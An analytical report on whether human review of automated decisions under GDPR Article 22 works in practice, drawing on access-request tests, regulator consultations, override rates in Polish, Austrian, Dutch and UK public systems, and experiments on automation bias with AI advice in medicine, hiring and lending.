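Asking about home insurance probably made the test easier for insurers to avoid. Paying a little more for household cover is arguably not a significant effect, in which case the insurers had no duty to explain and any explanation they gave was voluntary. The first Finnish company added that it did use automated decisions to accept or reject customers and to settle claims. The volunteers had not asked about those decisions, which matter much more to people.

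One letter per insurer also cannot show whether a company treats its customers alike. In Germany, twelve customers sent identically worded requests to eleven household insurers in spring 2021. Two of them had the same insurer, which sent one a list of factors and the other a description of how it calculated the price. Another customer heard nothing for two months, then telephoned and learned that no employee read the data protection mailbox. Another received a consent form for advertising. One insurer listed its factors and their weights, while two competitors withheld such detail as a trade secret.

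Regulators have a similarly poor impression of explanations in general. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, and 21 replied. Only three of the ten that answered the question said companies generally describe how their algorithms work when someone asks. Eleven of 16 thought such a description essential. These are officials' impressions, not counts of companies' replies, and officials mostly hear about requests that went badly.

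That bias is even stronger for gig workers. The Uber and Ola drivers who took their access requests to the Amsterdam courts had already failed to get what they wanted, so their cases don't show how often such requests succeed. *Chronicling GDPR Transparency Rights in Practice* (Dewitte and Ausloos, 2024) compares two rounds of access requests to online services, in 2020 and 2022. It describes the existing studies as disparate and hard to compare, so a single response rate for Europe would mean little.

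All these people asked for information, not for a company to reconsider a decision. The insurers' 92% is therefore evidence about whether a letter gets an answer, but not about whether a human would have looked at the premium again. A direct test would need customers who have been refused something, can prove an error in their file and ask for human intervention. Researchers could then record who replied and whether the proof changed the result. Such a test is harder to arrange than a letter about home insurance, because researchers must find real refusals that involve real mistakes.

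### What organisations say makes review hard

In March 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked for comments on its draft guidance on meaningful human intervention. Public bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics responded. Its summary of the responses, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), does not name the respondents or give the number who raised each point, so it shows a range of problems but not how common they are. Some respondents have an interest in making the requirement sound difficult to meet.

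Seven years after the GDPR took effect, many did not know when the rule applies and asked for definitions and examples of a "decision" and of a significant effect. An organisation that is unsure whether it makes automated decisions is unlikely to have set up a way to contest them.

Other respondents argued that people cannot meaningfully review a system if its model finds complex patterns that nobody can put into words. This goes further than the complaint that customers cannot understand an explanation, because here the reviewer does not understand the output either. The argument is somewhat overstated, since a clerk who cannot follow the model can still see that a missed payment belongs to someone else. But the clerk would have trouble judging whether an unusual score is a mistake or reflects a real pattern.

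Respondents also described specific ways reviewers go wrong, beyond the usual warnings about automation bias. A reviewer may follow the software for one group of people and trust their own judgement for another ("selective automation bias" in the summary). Reviewers also tend to concentrate on what the screen shows and forget what is missing, such as an explanation a bank customer never had the chance to give. Some respondents suggested control questions and mixed results to keep reviews from becoming routine. Others thought that a person should be involved earlier and that the software should not present a finished decision.

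Errors often come from choices managers made long before a case reaches a reviewer, such as which data to buy or where to set the threshold. Several respondents feared that organisations would still hold the reviewer responsible for the result, and that the reviewer's presence would make the system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. A reviewer in that position has a reason to follow the software, because it is easier to blame them for a wrong approval that contradicts it than for a wrong refusal that agrees with it. One modest remedy in the summary is a way for reviewers to record their disagreement.

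Some organisations do not control the software they use. Respondents asked whether a buyer can make demands of an outside developer or must accept the developer's choices, even when these limit what the buyer's reviewers can do.

The consultation dealt mainly with human involvement before a decision. Only a few respondents had questions about the review that a person can request afterwards under Article 22(3), and the resulting guidance, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), concentrates on the earlier stage. The small number of questions may reflect what the authority had asked, but it fits with the other evidence that organisations rarely receive challenges that mention the article.

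Large public bodies have trouble with the earlier stage too. In a policy response, the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, passed on the regulator's concerns about its automated selection tools, including that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate that it did. As with Uber's risk team, an outsider cannot tell which of these two failings applies.

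### Complaints about automated decisions

Complaint statistics could show how many people pursue the matter after an organisation has turned them down, but hardly any cover automated decisions separately. About half of the 21 data protection authorities that replied to Custers and Heijne in 2020 and 2021 kept figures on complaints about the right of access. Only two of them mentioned complaints about access to information on automated decisions or profiling, and each reported one case.

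The Maltese case predated the GDPR. In the Spanish case, CaixaBank Payments refused a man a credit card. He asked for his data, complained that the answer was incomplete, and won. Both cases concerned information, because Custers and Heijne had asked about the right of access. Their figures would not include someone who complained only that a company had refused a human review.

The Dutch authority's more recent numbers are much larger but no more specific. According to the law firm Linklaters, the authority received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, over 75% more than in 2024. Most of the complaints concerned people's rights over their data, above all access and erasure. Linklaters gives no separate figure for automated decisions. If a customer asked why software refused a loan and got no answer, their complaint would probably be counted under access.

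These totals also cast doubt on part of the Dutch survey. The 14 respondents who went to the authority are about 1% of the sample. The same share of the roughly 14.5 million Dutch adults would be nearly 140,000 people going to the authority about an unexplained adverse decision. Even at the record rate of 2025, the authority would need about ten years to receive that many complaints and tips on all subjects. Some respondents may only have telephoned, or may have confused the authority with another body, and panel members may be unusually willing to complain. Fourteen people are also too few for a reliable estimate.

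An authority could easily improve on this by asking on its complaint form whether the person thinks software made the decision and whether they asked for a human to review it. People would often have to guess the answer to the first question, but the second would at least show how many had asked for a review before they complained.

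## Records of how often staff depart from the algorithm

Complaint statistics provide little evidence about human review. Organisations could provide better evidence by using their logs to count how often staff change the software's proposals, but hardly any publish this override rate. The best-known rate is 0.58%, from Poland's job centres. It may well reflect rubber-stamping, but the percentage alone does not prove this, although people usually cite it as proof.

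### Why an override rate needs an error rate beside it

A low override rate may mean that the software is accurate or that staff approve whatever it proposes. To tell which, one needs a measure of how often the software is wrong that does not rely on staff corrections.

Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 500 are wrong, and staff change 58. The override rate is 0.58%. Even if each of the 58 changes corrected a real error, staff caught at most 11.6% of the errors (58 out of 500) and let 442 stand. If they also changed some decisions that were right, they caught fewer. In general,

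share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.

With only 60 errors among the 10,000 decisions, the same 58 changes could have corrected nearly all of them.

The agency could estimate its error rate by having experienced staff reassess a random sample of 400 files without seeing the software's proposals, which might influence them. If they found 20 errors, the estimate would be 5%, give or take about two percentage points. The 58 changes would then have corrected at most 8% to 20% of all errors. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that staff do not catch most errors.

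Errors are harder to define when the software makes a prediction. Someone else's missed payment in Anna's credit file is plainly a mistake. But if a model gives a jobseeker a 30% chance of finding work and she finds a job within a week, the model was not necessarily wrong. An auditor could still look for false data and overlooked facts, and ask whether a second counsellor would have put her in the same category.

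### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes it as decision support that advised staff which of three groups a person belonged in. The government began work on it in 2012, when registered unemployment had reached 13.4%. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered jobseekers received any active support, such as training.

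A counsellor interviewed each jobseeker at a computer. The software scored each answer and piece of demographic information from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2% were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III, the group the system considered furthest from work. The questions sounded open-ended, but the counsellor had to choose from fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work.

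Counsellors in Polish labour offices could change the profile that the software produced, but reportedly did so in only 0.58% of cases. Commentators usually attribute this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The figure is less well documented than its frequent use suggests. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon studied the scheme in 2015, using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people, but its summary, *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016), does not mention the figure.

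There is also no agreed error rate to compare with the 0.58%. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), note that restricted access to such algorithms often makes it impossible to know whether their statistical models were sound. Still, deference seems a much more likely explanation for the low rate than accuracy. For accuracy to explain it, a points system based on fixed answers would have had to put more than 99% of people in the correct group out of three. The reasons given for the low rate also have nothing to do with the quality of the software.

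Counsellors had little basis for disagreeing with a profiling result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that presenting profiling as technical and scientific progress helped policymakers justify keeping its rules secret. A counsellor who does not know how many points an answer carries can sense that a result is odd but cannot explain why to a supervisor.

The override rate may also understate the counsellors' influence, because it only measures disagreement that comes after the output. Counsellors entered the answers themselves, so they could pick whichever of the 22 obstacles seemed likely to lead to a better profile. The log would then record agreement with the software, although the counsellor had in effect chosen the result.

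Counsellors could not correct some of the errors. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the algorithm with the law it was supposed to apply and found discrepancies that affected people's rights. Earlier research had led them to expect that programmers and analysts would be responsible, but they trace the discrepancies largely to the labour ministry and the public employment services. A counsellor who followed the software was therefore applying choices that parliament had not made. An audit that only checked whether the software added up the points correctly would have missed these discrepancies.

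Jobseekers had no proper way to challenge their profile, and Panoptykon recommended giving them a right of appeal. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the scheme violated data protection standards because the ministry had regulated by ordinance what belonged in a statute. The ruling led a later government to withdraw the scheme. If parliament had passed the same rules as a statute, the ruling would have given counsellors no reason to look at the profiles more critically.

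### The Austrian counsellors' last word

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned a similar system called AMAS. It was meant to predict how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period, and to sort people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, education, health and care duties. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support on offer, but not expensive specialist training. The AMS defended the system by saying that its counsellors made the final assessment.

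*Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), recounts the early stages of the dispute. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, the day counsellors would have had to start using it, unless it had a proper legal basis by then. The authority also considered the system to breach Article 22 of the GDPR. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors, but reasoned that the guidelines did not bind the AMS in a way outsiders could check and that some counsellors might still rely on the score alone.

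The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It considered the guidelines and the counsellors' training sufficient to show that humans made the decisions. The authority had warned that shorter consultations would lead counsellors to adopt the scores routinely. The court regarded this as a question of whether the AMS enforced its own rules, which was outside the case, so it did not examine how often counsellors departed from the scores.

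The Supreme Administrative Court overturned this judgment in December 2023, applying the SCHUFA test to the scores. Under that test, the fact that counsellors made the final decision was not enough to take the system outside Article 22. Their training might show that they did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established which other factors counsellors considered or how much weight they gave them, so the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for findings on how counsellors actually used the score.

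On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land reports that the court found the counsellors' role "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Counsellors always interviewed jobseekers before assessing them. They could see an explanation of the classification and ask a specialist in their office to check whether it was plausible. They could also correct it, and the software could not overwrite the correction. The offices monitored how often counsellors made changes, so that managers could step in if someone accepted every score. The court saw no sign that counsellors would treat the score as decisive despite these safeguards.

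These are sensible arrangements, and considerably better than Poland's. But the published accounts of the judgment do not report how often counsellors changed the algorithm's results, which the monitoring should have shown. The system had run only as a voluntary pilot, which began at the end of 2018. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with the system after the ban. That presumably included the record of counsellors' changes. The court could therefore judge how the AMS had designed the review, but had much less evidence of how counsellors behaved, particularly under the workload of a national system.

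The design of AMAS gives a rough idea of how often counsellors should have overridden it. AMAS left out motivation, addiction, debt and housing, and recorded education at only three levels. The AMS told counsellors to consider such facts themselves. If those facts would change the category of one jobseeker in ten, an override rate near 10% would suggest that counsellors were following this instruction, while a rate of 0.5% would suggest that they were not. An organisation that defends its software by pointing to what its staff add should be able to estimate how often that addition changes the result.

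The AMS's victory had no practical effect because the tool had been deleted. VOL.AT reports that the deletion destroyed almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million, and that AMS head Johannes Kopf has ruled out reviving the project. He said one would probably use AI today instead of the regression calculations then used. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use. It adds that the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

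### High-risk files at the Dutch benefits office

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay large sums. The government resigned over it in January 2021. From 2013 the benefits office, then part of the tax service, used a model to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud, and the riskiest ones went to staff for a manual check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these caseworkers received no information on why the model had scored an application as high-risk.

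A caseworker in that position knows only that the computer flagged the case as suspicious. If the parent's documents are in order, the caseworker cannot tell whether the model is wrong or has detected something the documents do not show. Asking for more documents is the safe choice, but under the strict rules of the time a family could lose the whole benefit over a minor omission. The software was not the only cause, since teams of officials also pursued whole groups of parents on suspicion of organised fraud. Some of the worst decisions therefore involved plenty of human attention.

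An override rate means something different for a risk model that flags files for closer review. Staff who review loan refusals may reasonably agree with most of them, but many flagged files should turn out to be fine. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 100,000 applications, and 200 of those flagged contain a serious mistake. Careful caseworkers should clear the other 800, an override rate of 80%. If they clear only 300, they have wrongly upheld at least 500 flags, although an override rate of 30% sounds like vigorous review. The rate also doesn't measure the mistakes the model missed, because nobody looks at the 99,000 applications it didn't flag.

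The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax service €2.75 million in December 2021. The benefits office had unlawfully kept data on applicants' dual nationality, and had used nationality in the risk model and in its search for organised fraud. The authority considered both uses discriminatory. In April 2022 it fined the tax service €3.7 million for a blacklist that recorded suspicions of fraud, often without good grounds. Being listed had lasting consequences for people. Neither fine was for rubber-stamping, which is much harder to prove than the use of nationality in a model.

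*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports that Article 22 had hardly played a role in Dutch practice until the SCHUFA ruling, which caused near panic in the public sector. In March 2024 the state's lawyers advised that selecting a tax return for an extra check was probably a solely automated decision with a significant effect. No Dutch statute specifically permitted such decisions, so on that view government risk profiling was generally unlawful.

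The data protection authority took a milder view in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), its advice to the finance ministry. The authority advised that agencies may let software select files without a specific statute authorising this, provided that a human then meaningfully judges whether the person should face any consequences. An ordinary check does not in itself affect someone significantly, but automatically storing the risk label or sharing it for other purposes soon would. The official handling the file must know how the selection rule works and understand how it influences the final decision. The caseworkers in the childcare benefits scandal would not have met this requirement, because they did not know why they had been given a file.

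Çapkurt finds parts of this advice hard to reconcile with Article 22. She also points out that in SCHUFA the EU Court knew how banks responded to low scores. If an agency does not disclose how its officials respond to a risk score, neither the person affected nor a court can easily tell whether Article 22 applies. The override rate therefore helps determine whether people have a right to contest.

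For some of its selection tools, the tax service could not say how often staff disagreed with the software. In August 2025 the data protection authority asked it for a plan to test its tools against Article 22 and the rules on discrimination. According to the letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the service used more than 100 selection tools, and for over half of them the criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis. In some cases no human intervened, or the service did not know whether one did. The authority points out that the law does not always require human intervention, for instance where the final decision has no significant effect.

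The authority set a deadline of 1 December 2025 for the plan, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect and almost five years after the government resigned.

### Explaining only the rejections

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action an official should consider next for a particular person. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials after a year of freedom of information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* says these materials mention recommendations on deportation, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens could stay in the UK after Brexit.

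Officials can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, but to reject one they must write an explanation and tick boxes, according to Guardian reporting cited by EIN, an immigration law information service. A rejected recommendation also stays open to change for longer than an accepted one. If each rejection took three extra minutes, rejecting ten recommendations in a day would add half an hour of work. That is time the official could have spent on other cases, so an official with only mild doubts will probably accept the recommendation.

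The Home Office has described the tool to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, as a set of business rules that involves no profiling and makes no decisions. Staff consider each recommendation and accept or reject it, and there are no targets for either. The lack of targets removes one possible reason to defer to the tool, but it does not remove the extra work. Privacy International also describes heavy caseloads and punishing targets in the immigration system generally.

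Asking officials to explain rejections helps developers find faulty rules and makes it harder for an official to ignore the tool out of habit or prejudice. The same reasoning supports asking for reasons when officials accept a recommendation. Requiring them for every acceptance might produce thousands of identical sentences, but requiring them for a random 5% would give managers something to check. The log currently contains reasons only for rejections, which officials clearly did think about. If a court asked for examples of real review, as in the Uber case, the Home Office could produce those rejections, but they would not show whether anyone had considered the acceptances.

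Privacy International gives no figure for how often officials accept IPIC's recommendations, so the claim that they rubber-stamp them remains an inference from the tool's design. The Home Office could test the claim without an independent error rate by comparing how often officials reject recommendations in busy and quiet weeks. If the tool and the mix of cases stay the same but officials reject 12% in quiet weeks and 4% in busy ones, the difference must come from how much attention they pay. This would show that officials miss more errors when they are busy, though not how many they miss.

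The underlying data may be wrong. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which Home Office records gave people the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. The people concerned are best placed to notice such errors, but the Home Office does not tell them that the tool exists or how it uses their data. Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint also covers a second tool, which helps officials review the electronic tagging of migrants. Until migrants know about the first tool, the official using it is the only safeguard against a wrong recommendation, and that official has to do extra work to disagree.

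### Reversal rates where appealing is easy

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a social media platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user reasons. The user then has at least six months to complain electronically and free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute settlement body, though its decisions do not bind the platform. This right is separate from the one in Article 22 of the GDPR but resembles it, and people use it in very large numbers.

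The European Commission has reported that users challenged well over 100 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems from 2024 onwards, and that the platforms reversed roughly 30% of them. The independent bodies found against the platform in about half of the cases that reached them. The 30% figure is not directly comparable with Poland's 0.58%, because it is a share of contested decisions only, while the Polish figure is a share of all decisions.

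People who appeal are not a random sample of the people affected. A user whose holiday photo a filter has mistaken for pornography is much more likely to complain than someone who posted actual pornography and knows it. So contested decisions contain far more errors than decisions in general. An invented platform that removes a million posts, 5% of them wrongly, shows how large the effect can be:

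| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Users who appeal | 15,000 (30%) | 19,000 (2%) | 34,000 |
| Posts restored | 10,500 | 0 | 10,500 |

The reviewers here recognise 70% of the errors that reach them and never restore a post that was rightly removed. They reverse 31% of appealed removals (10,500 out of 34,000), although only 5% of all removals were wrong. The platform reversed 1.05% of all removals, which is not far from the Polish figure, and corrected 21% of its errors. Of the 39,500 errors that went uncorrected, 35,000 were never appealed and 4,500 were appealed but missed by a reviewer.

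The reversal rate can also change without any change in the software or the reviewers. If the platform made it slightly harder to appeal, so that only 0.5% of the rightly removed users did so, there would be 19,750 appeals and the reversal rate would rise to 53%, even though the platform had made the same mistakes and corrected the same number of them. The independent bodies' higher rate may partly reflect this kind of selection, since they only see users who lost once and still thought it worth continuing.

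Selection can also make errors look rarer than they are. Spammers may appeal every removal automatically, which lowers the reversal rate. Jobseekers who depend on a counsellor's goodwill may not dare to challenge a wrong profile, and people with little education or a poor command of the language may be more likely to suffer an error and less likely to contest it. A public body that receives few challenges and rejects nearly all of them may therefore be making very few mistakes, or mostly making mistakes that affect people who do not complain.

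Platforms also have less reason than most controllers to resist reversing a decision. Restoring a post costs almost nothing, whereas a lender that reverses a refusal puts €10,000 at risk, and a job centre that moves someone to a better profile has to find them a training place. Reviewers at a bank or job centre may therefore need stronger evidence before changing a decision, so a reversal rate of 30% on social media doesn't show what Anna could expect from her lender.

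## Experiments on people who review algorithmic decisions

Researchers can seldom tell from records of overrides and reversals whether the reviewer was right. In an experiment, they can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. In most of the newest experiments, from 2025 and 2026, people work with language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT.

### Wrong advice from language models

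Wrong advice from AI made doctors in Pakistan less accurate even though they had been trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors, held between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three. The average score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

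The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that made that comparison. In it, wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below their usual level.

The effect also appears in hiring, where the harm is discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people recruited online chose job applicants to interview. They read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants chose once without advice and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided.

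For high-status jobs, participants without advice favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates 75% of the time if the bias was towards them and 25% if it was against them, almost exactly the AI's own rates. Participants who considered the recommendations poor still shifted towards them in some conditions.

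Any choice among four equally good candidates is defensible, so these participants did not necessarily overlook anything in a CV. The discrimination shows up only across many choices, and each participant saw each kind of bias in just one set of CVs. Lead author Kyra Wilson says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless they were obvious. A reviewer who reconsiders one rejected application at a time is in much the same position as one who looks at a single Uber fare.

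The experiment closest to legal review concerns default judgments, which courts grant when the person being sued does not respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) begins with an audit of 188 debt collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted a default judgment. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment entirely. The audit also found inconsistencies that called for a smaller sum in 10% of the cases, and errors that needed correcting before judgment in 32%. Court staff can evidently miss many problems even without an algorithm to defer to.

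The researchers then worked with court lawyers and judges to build an assistant that checks a case against each legal requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the filings. In a test with 66 law students, those who used it reviewed each requirement 25.9% faster on average than those who worked unaided. The researchers conclude that such assistants could make court review more accurate as well as faster. These recommendations are easier to review than a choice between applicants, because the quoted document can show whether they are right. The students also had more time and resources than court staff usually do.

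### Hiring and lending staff at the Joint Research Centre

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Human resources and banking are the two fields where Article 22 of the GDPR matters most.

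The applicants were real people who had earlier done a small task for money. In the hiring version they added up numbers for five minutes, and in the lending version they decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the person they chose did well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

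The researchers told staff that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. In a sample screen, the man gets two plus signs for his gender and the woman gets two minus signs. Yet staff were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. This is hard to reconcile with Wilson's remark that people accept only biases that are not obvious.

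The staff did not follow either the fair model or the generic model very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This weak influence still changed how they discriminated by gender. Without advice, staff somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic model turned it into a preference for men. Staff also favoured Germans without advice, and the fair model did not remove that preference.

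The Commission's summary of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The results support that, although staff did not simply rubber-stamp the models' advice. They rejected good advice along with bad, and most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. A bank that saw these override rates in its logs might take them as a sign of good, independent review. Gaudeul and colleagues call the problem *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement.

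Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial summarised by *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

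People may also accept advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in which participants judged a teacher after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not defer more to an algorithm than to an expert who made the same prediction. If a lender's reviewers had a similar bias, they would be less likely to correct a wrong refusal for some customers than for others. Respondents to the Dutch consultation on human intervention had warned of this risk.

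The Joint Research Centre's data only partly support this. The paper concludes that staff followed the generic model more often when it agreed with their own preferences. However, those preferences influenced choices about as much without a model as with one, so staff seem to have already had these biases and kept them when using the model.

In interviews and workshops after the experiment, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. So a lender that gives a clerk formal authority to reverse a refusal also has to convince the clerk that it wants errors reversed.

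### Child-welfare staff who rejected wrong scores

The best evidence that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes comes from a real workplace. In August 2016, Allegheny County in the United States introduced a tool for the child-welfare hotline staff who decide whether reports of possible abuse or neglect warrant an investigation. The tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault sometimes made it display the wrong score.

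De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used data on 11,802 reports to compare the scores that workers saw with the scores the model should have shown. The highest-risk reports carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. They still declined 34% of these reports, and 43% of those that carried the label because of the fault. Both rates are far higher than the 0.58% reported from Polish job centres, although that rate covers all the software's outputs.

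Workers were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, and in about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest they were right. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. This is stronger evidence than the model's corrected score, which is only another prediction, because a social worker had visited these families.

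The results are less encouraging for families the tool wrongly marks as dangerous. Workers still ordered an investigation in 57% of cases with a false mandatory label, compared with about 45% of cases overall. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear ability to spot risk estimates that were too high. People who contest a decision are usually in the position of the wrongly flagged family rather than the child whose danger the tool has missed.

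Several features of the work probably helped. The workers had heard the call, which contained information the model did not use. They could see the correct data in the county's records even when the tool had miscounted them. The county expected them to treat the score as one consideration among several. And they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test these features separately because they were analysing past decisions. They also wonder whether call workers who start after the tool was introduced will do as well. But the contrast with the Dutch benefits office, whose caseworkers did not know why a file was flagged, suggests that these features may matter. Anna's clerk is more like the call workers if the file includes her bank statements, but more like the Dutch caseworkers if the screen shows only 0.84.

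### Testing the usual remedies

**Explanations** can improve decisions, but much depends on their form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no help, and the others saw the output of GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| What the radiologist saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Share who followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
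|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when the model showed step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a bare answer (last column). This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' belief that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases instead of 75%). In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. The reasoning may have helped mainly by providing better advice and making doctors more willing to accept it.

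Radiologists with the ranked list were the most likely to follow the model's first choice when it was wrong, even though the list offered alternatives. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and showing them a visual explanation did not eliminate the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

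**Training** has a mixed record. The Pakistani trial shows that a 20-hour course is not enough, but it had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that doctors benefit more from language models when they also learn how the models work. But using good advice and resisting bad advice are different skills, and a course could improve one without the other.

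Wilson and colleagues tested a measure closer to the bias training many employers offer. Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates. This shifted choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Professional experience protects reviewers from wrong suggestions more than a short course does, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

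There is less evidence that **warnings** work. Staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic model could make them discriminate, but followed it as readily as the fair one. The experiment had no group that used the generic model without a warning, so the warning may have had some effect, but it did not make staff reject the model's discriminatory advice in particular. An on-screen notice telling Anna's clerk that scores may contain errors would be even vaguer, because it would not identify which scores to doubt.

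**Deciding before seeing the output** is more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to commit to an answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced their overreliance most, so a company that chooses software based on what staff like may reject the most effective safeguard.

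A recent trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, compared doctors who saw an AI's opinion first with doctors who used it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, so the AI helped in either order, at least with a model that was usually right. The order should matter more when the AI is wrong, because a reviewer who has already written down why a loan seems affordable has to justify to themselves dropping that view.

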